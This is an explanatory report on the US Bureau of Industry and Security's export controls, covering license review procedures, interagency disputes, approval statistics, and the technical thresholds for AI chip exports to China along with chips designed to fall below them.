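# Can the US Bureau of Industry and Security Keep Up? Export Controls on Advanced Technology and Industry's Influence on Licensing

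## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does and how its task changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Examples include advanced semiconductors, radars and commercial aircraft. BIS writes the export rules, decides license applications, lists foreign parties that exporters may not freely supply, and investigates smuggling. It is small, with about 500 people according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, an article by two trade lawyers (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). In his February 2023 Senate testimony, *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, Kevin Wolf said export controls were once a "relatively obscure" compliance field but are now at the center of geopolitics. Wolf ran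 the bureau's licensing and rule-writing arm under President Obama and has since returned to private practice.

### Which exports need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The term "dual-use" describes the items covered only loosely, because the EAR also apply to purely civilian goods and to some military items that do not warrant control as munitions, according to the bureau's *Part 730*, the introduction to the regulations. The State Department licenses weapons proper, the Treasury runs sanctions programs, and BIS handles most of the rest. Only a relatively small percentage of exports subject to the EAR require a license application.

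The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* lists five facts about a transaction that determine the exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Gravity meters, for instance, have the code 6A007 and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then finds the destination's row in a table called the Country Chart. An X in that row under any of the item's reasons for control means that the sale needs a license, unless an exception in the regulations applies.

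Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are classed as EAR99, and most of them ship without a license. They can still need one because of the buyer or the use. For example, an ordinary commercial part needs a license if the seller knows it is going into a missile program. Exporters classify their own goods, though they can ask BIS for a ruling, so the system depends heavily on companies knowing their products and being honest about their customers.

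"Export" also has a wider meaning in law than in ordinary speech. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has legally exported it to the colleague's country. BIS reviewed 1,320 license applications for such "deemed exports" in 2019, about 4 percent of all the applications it received, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

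### Reach over goods made abroad

American items generally stay subject to the EAR after they leave the country, so a distributor in Singapore that resells one may need a license from BIS. BIS also claims authority on two legal grounds over many goods that foreign companies make.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is generally 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for a handful of countries, including Iran. A German machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American parts would therefore normally be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to India. For some goods, BIS has set the threshold at zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in the text of August 2026, applies the EAR to certain chipmaking machines bound for China if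 they contain even one listed integrated circuit of US origin, subject to some exclusions.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a good with no American parts can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Each version of the rule covers a class of products and a set of countries or customers, and a good must match both. There are now versions for Russia and Belarus, for certain companies on the Entity List (the BIS list of foreign parties to which exports need a license), and for chipmaking equipment. *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment, dates the rule to 1959 and argues that its recent growth is increasingly in tension with international and domestic law.

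Chip factories around the world use American machines and software, so this rule has given BIS a say over trade between third countries. When BIS wanted to restrict lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML, it asserted authority over them until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Extending the rule is easier than enforcing it, because for every good that a new version covers, someone has to find out what a foreign factory used to make the good and where the good was sent.

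### The two arms of the bureau

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the bureau as historically divided into Export Administration and Export Enforcement. Export Administration writes the regulations, reviews license applications with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, and works with foreign governments on common controls. Export Enforcement employs special agents to investigate violations, inspects foreign recipients, and advises companies on compliance.

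BIS's leaders now oversee newer work in addition to the two arms. Since fiscal year 2022 BIS has housed an office that polices foreign technology in American communications networks and supply chains. In January 2025, for example, it issued a rule against connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian components. BIS also runs the investigations behind "Section 232" tariffs, which require a finding that imports threaten national security. In 2026 the law firm Torres Trade Law expected both lines of work to keep growing.

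In 2024 Export Administration gained two senior posts, one for "strategic trade", which covers licensing, and one for "technology security". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the technology security official leads analysis and policy on US technological leadership, including emerging technology, the availability of rival products abroad and the effectiveness of controls. The creation of this post suggests that the bureau's task now extends beyond keeping missile parts from rogue buyers.

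### From the Soviet bloc to weapons proliferation

Modern US export controls began in 1940 with arms and munitions, and Congress extended them to civilian goods in 1942. They continued after the war because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices at home. The Export Control Act of 1949 added foreign policy and national security as standing grounds for controls. In the same year, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal and largely secret body in which most NATO members, later joined by Japan and Australia, agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states.

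CoCom had a great advantage over any successor because there was little trade to stop. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) points out that the Soviet Union and China did not seek open trade with the West, so their isolation worked as a kind of export control. Even so, American firms complained that US rules were stricter than those of its allies, and from 1969 Congress required the government to justify controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere.

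From the 1970s governments also formed groups to keep nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology from spreading: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that these groups worked in public, sought a wide membership and targeted behavior rather than named countries. That model became the norm after the Soviet collapse. The first Bush administration introduced "catch-all" controls, which cover even unlisted goods when they are headed for a weapons program. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and in 1996 its members joined other states, including Russia, to found the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar works by consensus, compliance with its lists is voluntary, and no member can block another's sale.

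Congress let the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapse in the same years. Presidents therefore kept US export controls in force from 1994 to 2018 by declaring a national emergency, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001.

### Technology security

ECRA ended that improvisation by giving BIS authority with no expiry date. It also gave BIS a new task, to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. (In July 2025 the introduction to the regulations still named the 1979 act, which ECRA had repealed, as the law they mainly implemented.) The first Trump administration then used export controls against Chinese targets, above all the telecommunications company Huawei.

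Two sets of rules in 2022 showed the change. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and a coalition of allies cut off exports to Russia of a wide range of goods, including basic commercial items. In October BIS, acting alone, restricted sales to China of high-performance computing chips and the equipment to make advanced semiconductors. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (May 2023) contrasted both with the "classical" controls Wolf had once administered, which were not aimed at particular countries and covered items closely tied to weapons. By spring 2024 his successor, Thea Rozman Kendler, was calling the threats from China's military modernization and from Russia the bureau's top priority, probably for years to come, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts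 Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*.

The newer aim is usually called technology security, which means using export controls to preserve a technological lead over rivals as well as to stop the spread of particular weapons. This is harder than the bureau's earlier task, and the larger workload is only part of the reason.

The most obvious difficulty is that Wassenaar is slow. The CSIS researchers estimate that it takes an average of three years to produce a new or revised control. That may be tolerable for a missile component whose design has barely changed in decades, but an AI chipmaker can release more than one new generation in that time.

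The question a licensing officer has to answer has also changed. In a nonproliferation case, the officer has to judge whether a particular buyer will divert the goods, such as a pump that could end up in a chemical weapons plant, and inspectors can visit to check. In a technology security case, the buyer may be a genuine cloud-computing company, and the concern is how much its purchase adds to the whole country's computing power, some of which the military might use. A site visit can't settle that. The goods are also commercial products with large civilian markets, so a refusal can cost an American firm far more than the loss of an occasional sale of laboratory equipment.

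Even willing allies may be unable to help. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf (2021) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the multilateral regimes mostly lack any mandate to address great-power competition, supply chain security or technological leadership, and that therefore so do the domestic laws that allies built around them. Russia can also veto proposals at Wassenaar. In 2024 the United States and several partners began to work around this veto with parallel national controls, an approach called "Wassenaar Minus One". Where no such group exists, BIS must either act alone, relying on the foreign direct product rule, or wait.

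Since 2025 the government has also used export controls as leverage in trade negotiations, which fits neither tradition. During its tariff conflict with China, the second Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear security relevance, then lifted the restrictions as part of a truce. The CSIS researchers argue that trading controls away like this makes them less credible to allies, who fear being left to enforce a rule that Washington has dropped. This is more a prediction than a finding, but the fear does give allies a reason not to adopt such controls, and Timura and Toussaint also report that BIS reduced its coordination with key allies over the same year.

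### Security and leadership

BIS has always had a double mandate. GAO describes its mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives through effective controls and by "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". In 1985 the Reagan administration moved export licensing out of Commerce's trade-promotion agency to separate regulation from promotion, but left it inside a department whose job is to support business.

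The law does not rank the two aims. The policy statement in ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the government to preserve American military superiority. It also limits controls to what is necessary after "full consideration" of their economic impact, and declares that technological leadership requires American firms to be competitive in global markets. Under its last clause, officials may use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives". Read literally, this is hard to satisfy, because a control that slows a rival's chip industry usually means that someone in the United States loses a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS guiding principles* come closer to ranking the aims. Under these principles, security is the "paramount concern", and the bureau should avoid harming competitiveness where there is no appreciable security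 benefit. That helps officials reject pointless controls but gives them little guidance when the benefit and the harm are both large.

The two aims seldom conflicted sharply in the nonproliferation era. They do now, because both sides of a dispute over a sale can appeal to "leadership". A chipmaker can argue that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps it ahead, while an opponent can reply that the chips themselves help Chinese firms catch up. Much depends on what the buyer would do if refused, and in particular on whether it could get enough of a comparable product elsewhere, which the regulations call foreign availability. The Congressional Research Service notes that a House hearing in 1969 dealt with the same problem. Officials might deny a sale because the American product was better, while companies answered that they had the business only because it was better, and that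 they would lose the market for good if they waited for competitors to close the gap.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) and the CSIS researchers disagree sharply on China. The committee charged that while US officials pursued economic engagement, China spent more than 20 years circumventing controls and acquiring American technology. The CSIS researchers worry that restrictions push China to replace American suppliers faster. They cite the brief ban on chip-design software in 2025. Beijing responded by moving funding to domestic firms and continued the effort after the ban ended. These positions are less opposed than they sound. The committee dates China's "indigenous innovation" strategy to 2006, long before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have created the drive for self-sufficiency, though they may well have sped it up. A decision on any given chip would need an estimate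 of how much they sped it up, which the CSIS researchers do not supply.

### What keeping up would mean

ECRA provides a basis for judging the bureau. It calls for an efficient process to update the controls regularly, a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system in which the agencies share information, and robust monitoring and investigation with the ability to stop unapproved transfers swiftly. In practice, this means issuing timely rules, making timely and sound license decisions, and detecting violations.

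A rule is timely if it takes effect while the technology still matters and covers the products that provide the capability. A hastily drafted threshold that companies can design around will soon need replacing. A missing rule may also reflect the administration's decision not to act rather than a lack of capacity at BIS, and more engineers would not change that decision. The CSIS researchers wrote in 2026 that since the truce with Beijing in late October 2025 the administration had in effect paused every export control action that might be seen to affect China.

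License decisions need to be judged on both speed and soundness. An office could avoid any backlog by approving every application the day it arrived, but that would defeat the purpose of licensing. Soundness is harder to observe from outside. It depends on whether reviewers had the relevant intelligence, whether the departments with military and technical expertise had a real say, and whether the conditions on a license fit the risk.

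Detection is the hardest task to measure because nobody knows how much controlled technology reaches forbidden users. BIS's cases include only the violations it found, so a rise in cases may reflect more smuggling or better policing. A broad new control on a valuable product adds to both licensing and detection work, because honest sellers apply for licenses and dishonest ones have a reason to smuggle. BIS told GAO that its work had grown significantly because of the Russia controls, closer scrutiny of exports to China, new duties under ECRA and the transfer of responsibility for many firearms exports from the State Department in 2020.

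## How a license application is decided

Exporters file license applications electronically. The government must decide each application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of the day BIS registers it. President Clinton set this deadline in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, still follows the order closely.

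### First review and the agencies' advice

BIS has nine days for its first review. A licensing officer checks whether the exporter has classified the item correctly, considers the end use and the reliability of each party, and looks at any available intelligence. If a document is missing, the officer asks for it. If the sale needs no license, BIS returns the application. If the other agencies have said they do not need to see that type of case, BIS can approve the application or announce that it intends to deny it without consulting them. BIS sends other cases simultaneously to the reviewing agencies: the departments of Defense (also called War since 2025), Energy and State.

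Defense focuses mainly on items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State has the widest remit, which includes missile technology, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. Commerce also makes a recommendation. Mi-Yong Kim, who ran the dispute process from 2015 to June 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that part of Commerce's job is to point out the drawbacks of a refusal, for example when a foreign competitor sells a good substitute. The department that runs the process is therefore often the one that raises the issue of foreign availability.

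A reviewing agency has 10 days to ask for missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite both the law and the regulation that support them. If it gives no recommendation in time, BIS may treat it as having no objection, so on paper an overstretched agency loses its say rather than delaying the sale.

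### When the agencies disagree

Disagreements go first to the Operating Committee, which consists of civil servants from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with non-voting members from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA. The chair, a Commerce employee appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, hears the agencies and then usually decides alone. The chair has 14 days after the deadline for the agencies' advice to decide, although BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes this as an average.

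The committee votes on only a few technologies. An order in the Federal Register (1996) introduced majority votes for commercial communication satellites and for the "hot section" of jet engines. Under *Section 4822* of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2018, the committee "may" also vote on emerging and foundational technologies.

An agency that objects to the chair's decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries or their deputies. The appeal must be made in writing by an official in a Senate-confirmed post. This committee, chaired by Commerce's assistant secretary for export administration, has 11 days to decide by vote. According to Kim, a tie leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place. With four departments voting, Defense therefore needs three votes to overturn the decision, and if Commerce supports it, Defense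 has to persuade both State and Energy.

The head of a department that loses the vote then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the board and votes on it with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The board has 11 days to decide, and a department that loses there has another five to appeal to the President. The applicant can't use any of these appeals, though it may present information to the Operating Committee in person.

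A hypothetical case illustrates the timeline. A California company wants to sell 2,000 AI chips to a data-center operator in Malaysia whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The sale needs a license because of the parent's location. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026, that this requirement applies when a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. BIS registers the application on January 4, 2027.

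| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 9 days | January 13 | BIS favors the sale and refers the file |
| Agencies' advice | 30 days | February 12 | State and Energy recommend approval with conditions, Defense recommends denial |
| Operating Committee | 14 days | February 26 | The chair approves the sale with conditions |
| Appeal | 5 days | March 3 | A senior Defense official appeals |
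| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 days | March 14 | The committee upholds the approval by three votes to one |
| Appeal | 5 days | March 19 | The Secretary of Defense appeals |
| Export Administration Review Board | 11 days | March 30 | The board upholds the approval |
| Appeal to the President | 5 days | April 4 | The Secretary of Defense writes to the President |

If Energy had changed sides in March, the vote would have been two to two and the approval would still have stood. The steps add up to exactly 90 days, so a case that reaches the President on the last day meets the limit. Neither the order nor the regulation sets a deadline for the President's answer.

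Almost no case goes that far. Kim wrote in 2021 that agencies had traditionally escalated about 1 percent of applications to the Operating Committee, and that 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went on to the Advisory Committee. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* shows similar proportions. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of those went further. Kim attributes much of the Operating Committee's extra work after 2019 to new rules on Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and military customers, which did not make clear what officials should approve.

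The chair's power is the most disputed feature of the system. Representative McCormick of Georgia attacked it in a March 2024 House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024). He argued that Commerce, which both sits on the committee and supplies its chair, may be overriding the other departments. He mainly cited a 60 percent increase in non-consensus decisions over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, which he then described as the chair ignoring everyone else 60 percent of the time. That is a mistake, because a rise from 50 such decisions to 80 would be a 60 percent increase regardless of the total number of decisions. He also cited a more relevant figure, that in over 10 percent of decisions the chair appears to have taken a position that only one other member supported.

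Kim had rejected a similar charge in 2021, while arguing against an earlier attempt in Congress to change the process. She wrote that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous advice, and that the chair departed from Defense's advice only where the facts or the regulations did not support it. She was defending her own decisions, and outsiders can't check either account because the files are not public. But three departments can already outvote Commerce at the Advisory Committee if they agree, and the agencies took only 45 cases there in fiscal 2023. Perhaps they found most of the chair's decisions acceptable, or perhaps an ordinary sale is not worth a senior official's time.

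The House passed McCormick's bill, which would have required a majority vote on exports to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, with the chair able to break ties. McCormick proposed the change again in June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

### What stops the clock

A decision can take much longer than 90 days, because some waiting time does not count toward the 90-day period. The count pauses while the applicant answers a request for information or agrees to a delay. It also pauses for a pre-license check (an inspection of the foreign recipient), for assurances from a foreign government about end use, for consultations that an international agreement requires, and for notices to Congress. The notice period is 30 days for certain sales to countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism.

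In the invented case, suppose Defense asks on January 20 who the data center's largest customers are. BIS asks the company that day, and Defense has the answer on February 10. Those 21 days aren't counted, so the final date moves from April 4 to April 25.

A pre-license check could take even longer. Officials have five days to request one and five to report their analysis, but the regulation sets no limit on the inspection itself. But these checks are too rare to explain long waits in general. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 54 of them in fiscal 2025, compared with about 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025.

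An agency that misses its 30-day deadline forfeits its objection, but BIS faces no comparable consequence for missing day 90. The exporter does not get its license by default and has to keep waiting. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the bureau's head citing reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

The detailed timetable for licensing appears to rest on the 1995 order, which a later president could rewrite. ECRA's text, in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, states only the "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the order, an opinion that does not bind the executive. Both the letter and BIS nevertheless call the 90-day limit statutory, and CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes ECRA as having codified the order.

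### Outcomes and review standards

BIS can approve an application (with or without conditions), deny it, or return it without action. An approval normally lasts four years and covers only the items, parties and end uses in the application. For goods, it also sets a maximum quantity and value. BIS can revoke a license without notice. As of July, it had revoked eight Huawei-related licenses in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

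Conditions restrict a sale further, for example by limiting who may receive a technology or requiring the recipient to report on its use. The exporter must pass them on in writing to the parties they bind. In many contested cases the argument is mainly over conditions, because a department that would refuse a sale without them may accept it with the right ones.

Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter stating its intent to deny, its legal grounds, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. Part 750 has no matching procedure for an outsider who objects to an approval.

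BIS returns an application without action if the application is incomplete or contains errors, or if the sale needs no license. If the exporter corrects the problem and files again, a new 90-day clock starts, and the sale counts as two applications in the statistics.

The outcome depends heavily on the review standard, which varies with the item, destination and customer. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the exporter shows good reason to approve it. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The standard also affects bargaining between departments. The Defense Department has to cite a regulatory basis when it recommends denial, and a presumption of denial supplies one. Without that presumption, it has to build its case from the facts of the sale.

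Changing the standard can therefore change many decisions even if the committees stay the same. In January 2026, BIS changed the standard for some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Kim says that export control officials had long told agencies that disliked an outcome to get the regulations changed rather than seek a decision that departed from the rules.

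### What approval rates can show

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 32,365 applications, or 85 percent. It returned 13 percent without action and denied only 2 percent. Critics often cite such numbers as proof that the bureau is lax or captured by the industry it regulates.

The approval rate can't show whether BIS is strict or lax, because companies choose which applications to file. Applying takes time and money, and an exporter that expects a refusal has little reason to do it. Suppose exporters are considering 100 sales, 80 of them harmless and 20 dangerous, and BIS would approve every harmless sale and no dangerous one. If the exporters apply for all 100, the approval rate is 80 percent. If they know the rules and apply for only five of the dangerous sales, the rate rises to 94 percent, even though BIS is just as strict. A high rate doesn't rule out lax review either, since an office that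 approved everything would also have one.

The overall approval rate also combines very different goods. About a third of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for less sensitive military items that had moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The largest buyers were Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS approved 92 percent of these applications and 82 percent of the rest.

The approval rate for China is lower. Shepardson of Reuters reported that the government approved 69.9 percent of China-related applications in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned the rest. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, told Congress that these approvals were "not loopholes".

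Export Compliance Daily reports that between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 license applications for exports to Chinese companies on the Entity List, or 67 percent. The approved licenses were worth about $335 billion, and the applications that BIS denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion, which makes the approval rate by value 38 percent. A license's value is the most the exporter may sell under it, so neither total measures actual trade.

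In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications. It contrasts more than 2,100 licenses for Entity List companies under Biden with only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A drop this large is hard to explain without a tougher policy. But the main text gives neither the number of applications for these companies nor an overall approval rate, so readers can't tell how many applications the bureau refused, how many were still pending, or how many companies never filed.

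Checking individual files is a better test. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2024) found that licensing officers' work was "adequate" in reducing the risk of inappropriate approvals for China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approvals and found none that was contrary to the regulations. This is evidence against gross carelessness, but the sample is small. If it was random, the result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 4 percent, or some 700 licenses. The auditors were also checking whether officers followed the rules, so an unwise approval could have passed.

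A 2025 law may soon allow Congress to judge more of these decisions. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) explains that Congress receives a yearly report under the law on certain applications, listing the applicant, recipient, item, value and decision. The law exempts the report from public disclosure.

### Removed conditions and denials used to get information

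Defense officials told GAO, for its June 2025 audit, that BIS had removed one or more conditions from each of seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed on them. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not told Defense, whose officials found out when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

BIS gave GAO a different account, saying it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the seven licenses. It had removed conditions from three others that repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and from the remaining two that concerned items or uses outside the sale. BIS said that all five removals followed a memorandum it had sent to the agencies in November 2014. The memorandum introduced a standard opening statement for every license, because some exporters were confused by conditions that repeated rules they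 already had to follow.

The departments dispute what that memorandum allows. Defense officials told GAO that it was outdated and confusing, and that it was unclear whether the agencies had ever agreed to it. They also said the leaders of both departments accept that it does not permit BIS to remove conditions without consultation. Officials at State and Energy agreed that BIS's guidance had led to misinterpretation.

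BIS's argument that the conditions were redundant has some merit. A license covers only the end use in the application, so an exporter that departs from it breaks the rules even without a condition. The argument is weaker for promises on other matters, such as reporting back after delivery, and GAO does not publish the wording of the conditions. Defense picked the seven cases, so they can't show how often BIS removes conditions this way, and GAO identifies no harm that followed from them. They do show that BIS changed agreed terms without telling one of the parties to the agreement. If a department had dropped its objection in return for a condition, removing that condition undid the agreement.

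BIS said it agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions and to send them to dispute resolution instead. GAO was not satisfied, because BIS had removed the conditions in the seven cases after dispute resolution was over.

The audit also found that agencies sometimes recommend denial to get information. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign companies in a separate classified system, and Energy officials said they do not always know that a report exists. A recommendation to deny sends the case to dispute resolution, and BIS then circulates the relevant material. The agencies told GAO that this can waste staff time and lengthen reviews. It also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because some of the 614 cases in fiscal 2023 may have involved no real disagreement. If an agency drops its objection after seeing the material, the chair's decision will look unanimous.

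GAO recommended that Commerce give the reviewing agencies access to all relevant information, consult them before changing their conditions, and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce concurred in June 2025. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

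## How controls on new technology are written and revised

BIS can only license goods that its rules cover, so someone first has to notice a new technology, decide whether it matters, and describe it precisely enough for an exporter to recognize it. For "emerging and foundational technologies", section 1758 of ECRA gives this job jointly to Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. The section covers only technologies that are essential to national security and not already controlled. Congress didn't define "emerging" or "foundational", but officials have generally used "emerging" for technology still in development, such as quantum computing, and "foundational" for mature technology that rivals can't yet match, such as some chipmaking equipment.

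### The section 1758 process

The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advisory committees that include industry experts. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. The public gets notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then sets the control, which must normally require a license for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department must propose that the relevant multilateral regime control the technology too. If the regime has not done so within three years, officials may decide whether to keep the US control without it.

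This process has produced fewer controls than its broad wording suggested. In November 2018 BIS published 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics, and asked the public which specific technologies in them deserved control. It then added items a few at a time, mostly after a multilateral regime had agreed on them, and never turned the categories into a general list. An early exception was a control that BIS imposed alone in January 2020 on software that automates the analysis of satellite images. In 2022 BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because the sorting was delaying controls. EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* reported that in August of that year BIS controlled four technologies that Wassenaar members had agreed on: two semiconductor materials, design software for a new type of transistor, and a combustion technique for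 gas turbines.

The most ambitious batch of controls came in September 2024 and covered quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing (3D printing) items. According to Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024), BIS aligned these controls with ones several partner countries had already adopted, which avoided the need for Russia's consent in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

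BIS imposed the AI chip controls under its general powers, not through this process. ECRA exempts the bureau from the usual legal duty to consult the public before making a rule, and BIS issued the main chip controls of 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 as interim final rules, which take effect before the public comment period ends. This saves months, but companies discover the flaws in a rule when they already have to follow it.

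### How a technical threshold works

A rule can't simply ban "chips that are good for training powerful AI", because an exporter has to be able to check a product against it. BIS therefore uses a number that anyone can calculate from a manufacturer's data sheet, called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

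Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a figure that already counts multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. If the formula left out bit length, the chip would score twice as high just for using less precise numbers.

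TPP does not account for a chip's memory or the speed of the links between chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the same TPP, 15,832, for the H100 and the later H200, although the H200 runs large AI models considerably better because its memory is much larger and faster. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

Thresholds become outdated as chipmakers design products that fall just below them and ordinary products improve enough to exceed them. BIS originally set the limit for a single chip at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020 with a TPP of about 4,990. By the end of 2022 Nvidia was selling a gaming card above the limit, and its B300 data-center chip now has a TPP of 54,000. A threshold that BIS leaves unchanged will gradually cover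 more civilian products, but raising it gives China access to better chips.

### The 2022 rule and the chips designed to fit beneath it

Under the rule of October 7, 2022, a chip needed a license for export to China if it reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the control by lowering either figure below its threshold.

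In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a slower link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia could legally sell both to China without a license. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can work around them to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

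BIS announced its revision on October 17, 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the bureau replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without a density test, a company could make several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and sell them for use together. Under the new test, a chip fell under the strictest control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips fell into a "gray zone" where the exporter had to notify BIS before a sale. BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third countries, and it applied the requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they were located.

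The revision came eleven months after the announcement of the A800. It took effect a month later, on November 17, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). This was quick compared with Wassenaar, where a new control takes about three years, but it was still about half the roughly two years between generations of the product.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. The gray zone began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It is debatable whether this was a gap in the rule. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so the rule did limit computing power. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and the rule did not limit memory speed for such chips. The government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025, when it informed Nvidia by letter.

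### The foundry gap

A limit on chip performance works only if the exporter knows what the chip is and whom it is for. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, may not know either. In October 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

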